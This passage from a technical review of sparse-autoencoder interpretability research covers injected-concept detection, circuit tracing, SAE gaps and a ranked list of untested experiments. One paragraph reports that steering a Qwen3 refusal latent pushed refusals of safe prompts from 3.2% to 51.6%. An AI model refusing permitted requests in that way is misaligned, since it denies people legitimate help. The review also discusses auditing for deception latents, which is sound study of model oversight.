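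The repeat tests the same claim as the original and supports it, but the "thought" may be little more than preparation to say the word. Gemma represented the word most strongly on tokens such as "the" and "of", where it could plausibly come next. In 712 of the 2,500 trials where Gemma was instructed to think about the word, it also failed to copy the sentence exactly, usually because it inserted the word. The researcher excluded these trials, and doing so probably made the measured effect smaller.

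### Noticing an injected concept

In the same paper's best-known experiment, the researchers added a concept's direction to Claude's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), written partly by Anthropic researchers, repeats this on Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts. At the best setting, Gemma detected about 39% of injections and never reported one that wasn't there. The 39% includes trials where Gemma noticed an injection but named the wrong concept, so it is not comparable with Claude's 20%. The base model claimed to detect something in about 40% of trials, with or without an injection. The Allen Institute has released checkpoints from each stage of Olmo 3.1 32B's training, and in that model the ability first appeared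 after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

One objection is that any strong edit might make a model more likely to say yes. Theia Vogel and Victor Godet, who tested other open models, raised versions of this concern. Godet found that steering Mistral 22B shifted its answers to questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3 about as much as its answers about injected thoughts. The lack of false alarms in Gemma doesn't rule out this effect, because those trials had no edit.

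*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* offers a better test, which adds or subtracts the difference between two concepts. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, at most one of these could trigger a detection. For pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, both adding and subtracting triggered a detection 23.3% of the time. A general push towards "yes" therefore can't fully explain detection, though it may still contribute.

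The result varies widely with the model and prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026) mainly studies Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, where accurate information about introspection in the prompt raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%. In Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy was 75.2% under one condition with no document about introspection in the prompt. Adding a document in favour of introspection lowered accuracy to 37.9%, mostly because false alarms rose to 97%. Llama was also worse than Qwen at identifying the injected concept. These repeats therefore support only the claim that some open models can detect some injections under suitable prompts.

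### How researchers trace circuits

Steering shows that a latent can affect the output, but a circuit also specifies the steps in between. Samuel Marks and colleagues developed a method for finding "sparse feature circuits" with SAEs. It starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a number $m$ that measures how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". The steps are:

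1. Run both prompts and write the activation at each site as a sum of latents plus an error $e$, the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct:

$$x = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + e$$

2. Estimate each latent's effect by multiplying the change in its value by the slope of $m$:

$$\text{effect}_i \approx (z_i' - z_i)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

3. Estimate the effect of the error in the same way.
4. Keep the latents and errors with large effects as nodes, and estimate the links between them.
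5. Remove everything else and check how much of the model's preference survives.

If a latent rises from 0 to 2 and the slope is 0.5, its estimated effect is 1. If the error at the same site has an effect of 0.6, the circuit needs an "error node" to reproduce the behaviour. The node makes the sum correct, but it does not explain the behaviour because nobody knows what the error represents. The estimate also assumes that the effect is proportional to the change, which is false for latents that matter only above some threshold. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the estimated links are candidates that need separate tests.

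MLPs make the links hard to interpret. The effect of a latent before an MLP on one after it passes through thousands of neurons and depends on what else is active. Transcoders replace this step with a sparse one. If latent $i$ writes the direction $d_i$ and a later latent $j$ reads the direction $w_j$, the contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot w_j)$$

This holds along a direct path when the attention patterns and the model's rescaling of activations stay fixed at their values for the prompt. Suppose latent $j$ receives 1.2 from one earlier latent, 0.5 from another and 0.8 from transcoder errors. The errors then supply 0.8 of the total 2.5, so 32% of the latent's input is unexplained.

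Circuit tracing starts from an output token, follows the contributions to it backwards and drops the weak ones. This produces an attribution graph, which researchers check by changing latents in the real model. Because the attention patterns stay fixed, the graph can show which information moved between tokens but not why attention moved it.

Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues argued in 2025 that transcoders are also easier to interpret than SAEs. They trained both on the same model and data, and the transcoders' latents got better automated interpretability scores. Adding a direct linear path from the transcoder's input to its output improved reconstruction without lowering these scores. The results are a reason to prefer transcoders when latents need to be easy to label. But a transcoder could predict an MLP's output well using different steps from the MLP, and a score based on labels would not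 detect the difference.

### What the public tools have reproduced

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for making attribution graphs of open models, which can be viewed on Neuronpedia. Anthropic says only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the model's steps. Lin's *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (2025) reports that by August the website had added graphs for Qwen3 4B and a way to steer with their latents. Neuronpedia has since listed support for TopK transcoders and an OpenMOSS tool that also traces attention, which partly fills the gap left by fixed attention patterns.

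Also in August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published replications and extensions of circuit tracing. The researchers came from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Because Anthropic had done the original work, this was not an independent check.

Goodfire tested cross-layer transcoders on a known mechanism. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues had worked out how GPT-2 completes phrases such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. Goodfire concluded that the transcoders could find interesting structure with limited human guidance, but it also saw hints that different sparse models may break the same mechanism into different parts. Using a known mechanism makes mistakes easier to spot, but it is a weaker test than finding an unknown circuit because the researchers knew what to look for.

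The unexplained share of a graph depends on the prompt, the transcoders and how many weak links the researcher drops, so the share from one graph does not describe the method in general. Anyone who publishes a graph should report how much of the output passes through error nodes before and after dropping links.

### A circuit for detecting injections

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses Gemma Scope 2 transcoders to trace how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. In the proposed circuit, "gate" latents in later layers make the model answer no by default. An injection activates many "evidence carrier" latents in the layers just after the injection point, and these suppress the gates.

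The researchers chose as gates the 200 latents that pushed the output most strongly towards "No". In runs with an injection, resetting the gates to their values from a run without one lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from a run with an injection into a run without one made Gemma report an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time. The gates account for roughly three quarters of detections by the first test and just under two thirds by the second.

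Resetting the 200 latents that pushed most strongly towards "Yes" hardly changed detection, and copying them produced almost no detection. A researcher relying only on the estimated contributions would have included them in the circuit.

The first stage has hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and removing the top-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly. Removing all the carriers for the main gate roughly doubled its activation, as the proposed circuit predicts. The experiments therefore support the overall mechanism, but the first stage can't be written as a short list of latents with known meanings. Many of the gates respond to negative answers in general, so they may be part of a general mechanism for answering "No" rather than one specific to introspection.

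Even a successful edit can suggest the wrong circuit. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an argument by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues that a simple case can illustrate. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first tracks a concept but has no effect on the output, while the second affects the output but is normally zero. One prompt gives $(2, 0)$ and another gives $(0, 0)$. A researcher copies the first activation's component along the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ into the second, which becomes

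$$(0,0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (1, 1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1, and the output changes because the edit has opened a route that the model was not using. This change could be mistaken for evidence that the direction carries the concept to the output in the unedited model. The opposite error is possible when two routes carry the same information, because removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged even though the model uses both.

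## What has hardly been tested

Most of the probes, steering experiments and circuits described so far rely on a few small models, English text and automated scores. Researchers could fill some of these gaps at little cost with SAEs that anyone can already download, but other gaps require new training on expensive hardware.

### Counting the studies

Lamsiyah and colleagues searched the literature up to 12 October 2026 and sorted the 138 studies they kept by main topic:

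| Topic | Studies | Of which dated 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for studying latents | 33 | 16 |
| Dictionary design | 28 | 10 |
| Circuits and reasoning | 20 | 9 |
| Safety and alignment | 17 | 9 |
| Knowledge and retrieval | 12 | 6 |
| Speech, images and other media | 12 | 11 |
| Linguistic structure | 8 | 3 |
| Text analysis | 8 | 2 |

The studies in the first two rows, 44% of the total, are mainly about SAEs themselves rather than what they reveal about language models. Eight studies are mainly about linguistic structure, and seven more cover it but have another main topic. At least 55 studies use an SAE to edit something or build a system, but at most 12 trace how one part of a computation depends on another.

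Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that these counts cover only the studies they selected, so a gap in the counts doesn't prove that nobody has run the experiment. The counts also don't separate studies by model or language. Of the six studies that the survey describes in most detail, one used artificial data and the other five used only GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and 8B Llama models. These six studies aren't a representative sample, but most of the replications described earlier used the same models or the even smaller Pythia models.

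### The largest models

DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, has two public SAEs, and Llama 3.3 70B has one. SAE suites that cover every layer stop at 27 billion parameters for dense models and 35 billion for mixture-of-experts models. Developers have released stronger open-weight models since R1 came out in January 2025, and results from the well-studied models may not hold for them.

Memory requirements explain much of the gap between sparse autoencoder (SAE) work on small models and on models as large as DeepSeek-R1. An SAE with 32 latents per activation dimension has $64d^2$ weights, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. That is about 340 million weights for Gemma 2 2B and 3.3 billion for R1, whose activations have 7,168 dimensions. Training the R1 SAE would take some 53 gigabytes of memory. R1 itself also has to run to produce the activations, and at one byte per parameter it takes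 up 671 gigabytes, more than a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold.

Even a company lab can run short of computing power on small models. He et al., most of whom work at Alibaba, trained their Qwen3 SAEs on 14 GPUs. When they published, they had covered only nine of the 8B model's 36 layers.

### From base models to tuned ones

Most released SAEs come from base models, while most people use tuned ones. Researchers therefore often apply a base model's SAE to its tuned version. According to Lieberum and colleagues, Kissane and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that such an SAE can reconstruct the tuned model's activations faithfully. The table gives four other tests:

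| Work | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Llama Scope* (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | The base SAE raises the loss by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the tuned one |
| *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) | Gemma 2 2B | The base SAE raises the loss by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the tuned one |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | On answers by the tuned model, the base SAE does almost as well as one trained on the tuned model |
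| *DLM-Scope* (2026) | Dream 7B, which generates text by diffusion instead of token by token | Base and tuned SAEs work similarly in the tuned model at layers 1 to 23, but not at layer 27, the deepest |

The OpenMOSS team advises against reading the Llama result as evidence that the SAE fits the tuned model better than the model it was trained on, since the tuned model's tasks may be less sensitive to errors. The Gemma 2 2B figures show that the SAE does about equally badly in both models. An added loss of 0.863 means that the model gives the correct next token, on (geometric) average, only 42% of the probability it gives without the SAE. The comparisons for Gemma 2 9B and Dream are more informative because each tests two SAEs in the same tuned model.

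All four tests measure reconstruction or prediction, not whether a latent keeps its meaning. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features, but also adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. If that is right, the usual test would miss the features that tuning added. A better test would check whether labels written for the base model predict the same latents' activity in conversations with the tuned model. It would also involve training an SAE on the tuned model from fresh random weights and looking for latents with no counterpart in the base SAE. Gemma Scope 2's tuned SAEs can't be used for this comparison because they started as copies of the base ones.

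*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses a Gemma Scope 2 SAE to follow Gemma 3 1B through fine-tuning on four tasks. Because the SAE is fixed, the paper treats any change in its latents as a real change in the model. That is fair, but the latents' labels can still mislead. If the SAE has latents for the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and fine-tuning creates a new feature along $(0.6, 0.8)$, both old latents become more active, and no latent represents the new feature separately.

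The steering results from SAEs trained directly on tuned models are mixed. He et al. found a refusal latent for the tuned Qwen3 4B from a single refused prompt. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, steering with this latent raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 68.5% to 95%, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts from 3.2% to 51.6%. The latent therefore mostly makes the model refuse more prompts of both kinds.

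### Reasoning or the vocabulary of reasoning

Reasoning models write long chains of reasoning with many stock phrases. A latent that is more active on such text could be responding to the reasoning or just to the phrases. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They selected latents that were more active on reasoning than on other text, then inserted a few of each latent's associated tokens into text without reasoning. Depending on the combination, this activated 45% to 90% of the latents.

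The remaining latents depended on context, so Ma and colleagues had a language model look for counterexamples. It produced text that activated the latents but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that kept the meaning but suppressed the latents. This is strong evidence against the labels but weaker evidence against using the latents for steering, since a latent that responds to a phrase can still change how a model works through a problem.

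A fair search for reasoning latents would vary the reasoning in a text separately from its wording. For example, it could compare the same proof with and without "therefore" and "wait", and include a recipe that contains both words. Researchers could run this test on the SAEs for Olmo 3 or the R1 distillations, models trained to reason at length.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router picks a few experts for each token and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by a weight. This makes it possible to calculate exactly how much each expert contributes to a latent. If expert $j$ has router weight $g_j$ and output $u_j$, and the latent detects direction $w$ with bias $b$, the latent's value when it is active is

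$$z = \sum_j g_j\,(w \cdot u_j) + b$$

An expert with a router weight of 0.2 and $w \cdot u = 10$ contributes 2, while one with a router weight of 0.3 and $w \cdot u = 1$ contributes 0.3. Counting how often the router picks each expert would not show this difference.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, applied this formula to three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose router picks eight of 128 experts per token. Each of their SAEs had about a million latents. At layer 30, the largest router weight averaged 0.23, but the expert that contributed most to a latent supplied 51% of its positive input. They count an expert as dominant if it supplies at least 20% of a latent's input on average, and between 57% and 62% of latents had exactly one dominant expert. Labels written by GPT-5.5 suggested narrow roles for experts, such as Java for one and front-end web code for another.

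Some of this concentration may come from the method. Eight experts contribute unequally to almost any direction, so SAEs with random encoders would be a useful control. A latent that detects a single token would also appear to have one or two dominant experts if the router usually sends that token to the same ones. A stronger test of the Java expert would be to switch it off and check whether the model's performance drops more on Java than on other programming languages.

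*RouterInterp* (2026) also uses SAEs to study how routers divide work among experts, so this gap is closing. Repeating the work would not require new SAEs, because Qwen-Scope covers all 48 layers of the base version of the same model. The formula also works for Qwen-Scope's residual-stream SAEs, with one extra term for what the stream already contained.

### Languages other than English

Researchers have found latents that respond to the same topic in several languages, such as the coffee latents in Llama, but this doesn't show whether an SAE covers other languages as well as it covers English. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B that EleutherAI trained on a multilingual collection, and Gemma Scope SAEs, which it describes as trained mainly on English. The two sets are also for different language models, so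 comparing them can't show what the multilingual text contributed.

Small SAEs trained separately for each language have a different problem, which is too little training text. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) describes SAEs with 114,688 latents for Qwen2.5 7B, each trained on 300,000 to 420,000 tokens of spatial reasoning tasks. That is fewer than four tokens per latent. On one task, the reconstruction error was 0.136 in English, 0.252 in Arabic and 0.798 in Chinese, yet explained variance was above 99.6% in all three. High explained variance is weak evidence of good reconstruction here, because Delisle and Tan found that a single direction can hold about 99.9% of this model's variance. With so little training text, the differences in error don't show that the model is harder to interpret in Chinese.

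Lamsiyah and colleagues describe more targeted work, including Chinese and English grammatical contrasts, verb tense and small Italian models. They also stress that a latent for a language may only detect its script. Testing a "Hindi" latent on Hindi written in Latin letters would help show which it detects. If the latent does not activate on romanized Hindi but does activate on Marathi, which uses the same script as Hindi, it is detecting the script.

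The missing experiment is to train two SAEs on the same multilingual model with the same settings, one on English text and one on a balanced mixture of languages. Running both on translated sentences could then show how many concepts each detects in each language. Researchers should also test whether steering with a latent found in English has the same effect in the other languages, since similar activity alone doesn't establish a shared function.

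### Rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues estimated that rare concepts need very wide dictionaries. The amount of training text also limits which concepts a dictionary can learn. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens has a 61% chance of never appearing in 500 million tokens. The problem is worse in languages that make up a small share of the text. If a language makes up 0.1% of those 500 million tokens, a concept found once in every 100,000 tokens of that language appears only about five times.

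According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, training an SAE on more text about the subject of interest and giving the largest errors extra weight improves access to rare concepts. But this requires knowing roughly what to look for, which weakens the case for SAEs as a way to find unknown dangers.

Another method sets targets for how often latents should be active. In artificial data with 128 known features, it recovered all of them when its targets included their true frequency, but only 3.9% when they did not. Nobody knows the true frequencies in a real model, so full recovery is a best case.

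Olmo 3's training text is public, so researchers could use it to test coverage directly. They could choose concepts that occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion tokens, write examples of each, and train an ordinary probe to detect it in the activations. They would then look for a latent that detects the same concept. If the probe detects a concept but no latent does, the SAE has missed it. If both fail, the model may not represent the concept at all. The results would give a rough miss rate at each frequency, which is needed to judge any argument that a dangerous concept is absent because an SAE didn't find it.

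### What the reconstruction leaves out

The error in a reconstruction has more than one source. Let $x^*$ be the best reconstruction of $x$ that the dictionary allows with the same number of active latents. Then

$$x - \hat{x} = (x - x^*) + (x^* - \hat{x})$$

The first term arises because the dictionary lacks the right directions. The second arises because the encoder estimates all latents in one step and can get them wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work on Gemma 2 2B that compares the encoder with a 200-step search for each activation, and note that the encoder can do worse than such a search. A better encoder would reduce only the second term.

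It matters more whether the first term contains concepts that the model uses. The language-steering benchmark, where the plain activation difference scored about twice as high as its SAE version, suggests an easy test. The SAE version leaves out the difference between the average reconstruction errors on the two sets of examples. Someone could steer with that difference alone, and with a random direction of the same length as a control. If the difference in errors makes the model change language and the random direction does not, the SAE has left out something that can control the model's behaviour. If the difference in errors has no effect, the SAE version's low score probably has another cause, such as the choice of layer.

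Researchers could train probes on the errors to answer the same question for the 113 classification tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. If a property were easy to detect in the errors but not in the latents, they could name something specific that the latents omit.

### Days of the week on a circle

SAEs give each latent one direction, so they suit concepts that vary in how strongly they are present. Some concepts have an internal order instead. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows that the days of the week form a ring in layer 8 of Mistral 7B, as do the months. Moving an activation around either ring changes which day or month the model predicts.

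Suppose the ring has a radius of 1, with Monday at $(1, 0)$ and each later day another 51.4 degrees around. Tuesday is at $(0.62, 0.78)$. An SAE could represent the ring with four latents, one for each direction along each axis. Every day except Monday would need two active latents, and the L1 penalty would average 1.27 times $\lambda$. With seven latents, one per day, only one is active at a time and the average is $\lambda$. Training for sparsity therefore favours seven latents.

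Each of the seven day features would have an excellent label and probably a high autointerp score, but the list wouldn't show that the days form a cycle. Steering from Monday to Tuesday would also go wrong. Adding the Tuesday direction at strength 1 to a Monday activation gives $(1.62, 0.78)$, which points halfway between the two days and is 80% too long. Rotating the activation by 51.4 degrees gives Tuesday exactly. A researcher could still recover the ring by comparing the seven decoder directions, but would first have to suspect that they belong together.

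The number of latents grows if a concept varies continuously, as age does. To rebuild any point on a circle to within 10% of its radius with one active latent, an SAE needs 32 evenly spaced directions. For 5% it needs 63. More generally, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that for a feature with $d$ dimensions and fewer than $d$ active latents, say $k$, the number of directions grows at least in proportion to

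$$\left(\frac{\text{size of the feature}}{\text{permitted error}}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

An L1 penalty provably rewards extra directions even when a few can already reconstruct the feature exactly, but the proof doesn't cover TopK.

Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, SASA, replaces single latents with groups that each span several dimensions. It keeps a few groups active per token and penalises groups that use more dimensions than they need. A SASA dictionary would ideally represent all seven days of the week in one two-dimensional group. In Mistral, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 ordinary latents and eight SASA groups that responded to the names of months. Twelve of the latents accounted for 28% of the activity, while two of the groups accounted for 67%. One group represented all the months as a ring in calendar order.

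Comparing eight groups with 77 latents overstates SASA's advantage, because each group can contain several directions. SASA still did not reduce the months to a single group. In GPT-2, SASA had less absorption than ordinary SAEs with the same budget but reconstructed activations less accurately.

The structure in days, months and ages is easy to find because people already know their order. It is much less clear how many of a model's features have this kind of structure. If most do, a list of single latents is the wrong way to describe a model, even if each latent scores well. To find out, researchers could take clusters of similar latents from a released SAE and check whether moving within a cluster changes the model's output more predictably than steering with one latent at a time.

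### Agreement between suites

Retraining an SAE with another seed shows how much the results of one group's recipe depend on chance. Comparing suites from different groups also shows how much results depend on the recipe and the training text. The best pair available may be the SAEs by Goodfire and Arditi for layer 19 of the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, provided both number the layers the same way. The two Qwen suites also overlap, but one covers base models and the other tuned models, so differences between the SAEs could come from the models.

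A comparison of two SAEs should match their latents by direction, check whether each pair is active on the same new text, and then steer with both. It also has to put the two SAEs on the same scale. Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found that the decoder directions of 40 Llama Scope latents ranged in length from 0.87 to 2.14, while Gemma Scope's all had length one. They had to steer Gemma 75 to 100 times as strongly as Llama, probably because Gemma's activations are far larger. They mainly attribute this to the difference in decoder lengths, but that can't be right, because their formula divides by the length before steering.

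### Human judges

The most careful human rating of latents is still the one by Bricken and colleagues in 2023, in which one co-author rated latents from a one-layer model. Later work has relied mainly on language models to write and check labels. Presa and de Oliveira, for instance, used five language models to judge whether steering had produced each of 27 emotions, and listed human evaluation as a possible extension. Llama did much better than Gemma when the judges had to decide whether a text "primarily expresses" an emotion, but the two were nearly level when the text only had to "plausibly evoke" it. Human readers could help decide which criterion is closer to what people mean by an emotional text.

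A useful study would give several independent raters a random mixture of neurons, latents from ordinary SAEs and latents from SAEs with random parts, without telling them which is which. Three raters who spend five minutes on each of 300 units would need 75 hours in total. The raters should see weak activations and near misses as well as the strongest examples, which on their own make almost any latent look clearer than it is.

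### Repeats of the negative results

Sceptical findings need independent repeats as much as the original claims did. Most have had a partial check:

| Finding | Independent evidence so far | Missing repeat |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs for random models get good labels (Heap and colleagues) | Gerasimov and colleagues also found many accurate labels in a random GPT-2 | Newer models, with different models writing and testing labels |
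| Many latents change with the seed (Paulo and Belrose) | Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement in GPT-2, by a looser rule | Llama 3 8B, scored by both rules |
| SAE probes are no better than ordinary ones (Kantamneni and colleagues) | Google DeepMind found the same, but the two studies share an author | The tasks on which Gallifant and colleagues found an advantage, with stronger baselines |
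| SAEs steer worse than a plain direction (Wu and colleagues) | The language benchmark agrees, while Liu and colleagues mostly found the opposite | One set of tasks, with the same examples and tuning for every method |
| SAEs with random parts score almost as well (Korznikov and colleagues) | Chanin's fully random SAE did clearly worse, but it is a different control | The original controls, with more seeds |

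The steering result is the least settled because the studies conflict on which method is better. The result for random models is better supported, since two groups found it in different model families.

### Which gaps to fill first

The list below ranks experiments by how much their results could change the overall verdict on SAEs, then by cost for those with similar effects. The costs are rough estimates.

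| Rank | Gap | What an answer could change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human judgement with random controls | Whether latents are as interpretable as automated scores suggest | About 75 hours of rating |
| 2 | Content of the reconstruction error | Whether an SAE omits concepts that affect behaviour | Low, with released SAEs |
| 3 | Rare concepts of known frequency | Whether a missing latent is evidence of a missing concept | Low to moderate |
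| 4 | Repeats of the negative results | Whether SAEs have any advantage for known concepts | Moderate |
| 5 | Features with several dimensions | Whether single latents are the right unit | Moderate to high |
| 6 | Tuned and reasoning models | Whether labels hold in the models people use | Low to moderate |
| 7 | Agreement between suites | How far findings depend on one group's recipe | Low |
| 8 | Languages other than English | How widely the findings apply | Moderate |
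| 9 | Mixture-of-experts models | Whether the findings carry over to this design | Low to moderate |
| 10 | The largest open models | Whether the findings hold at that size | Very high |

Tests with human judges come first because nearly every claim about interpretability now depends on automated labels, which can look good even for an untrained model. The next two gaps matter most for safety. An auditor who finds no latent for deception needs to know how often an SAE misses a concept that the model has. Testing features with several dimensions could change the verdict on SAEs just as much, but a full answer requires new kinds of SAE and a way to find unexpected structures.

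Comparing suites would take little compute, but it ranks lower because experiments with different seeds already suggest that suites will partly disagree. Work on languages and mixture-of-experts models would mostly extend existing findings or show their limits. The largest models rank last because testing them takes so much compute, though they may matter most in practice. Until the less demanding tests are done, a poor result on a very large model would be hard to interpret, since the SAE, the labels or the model's size could be the cause.
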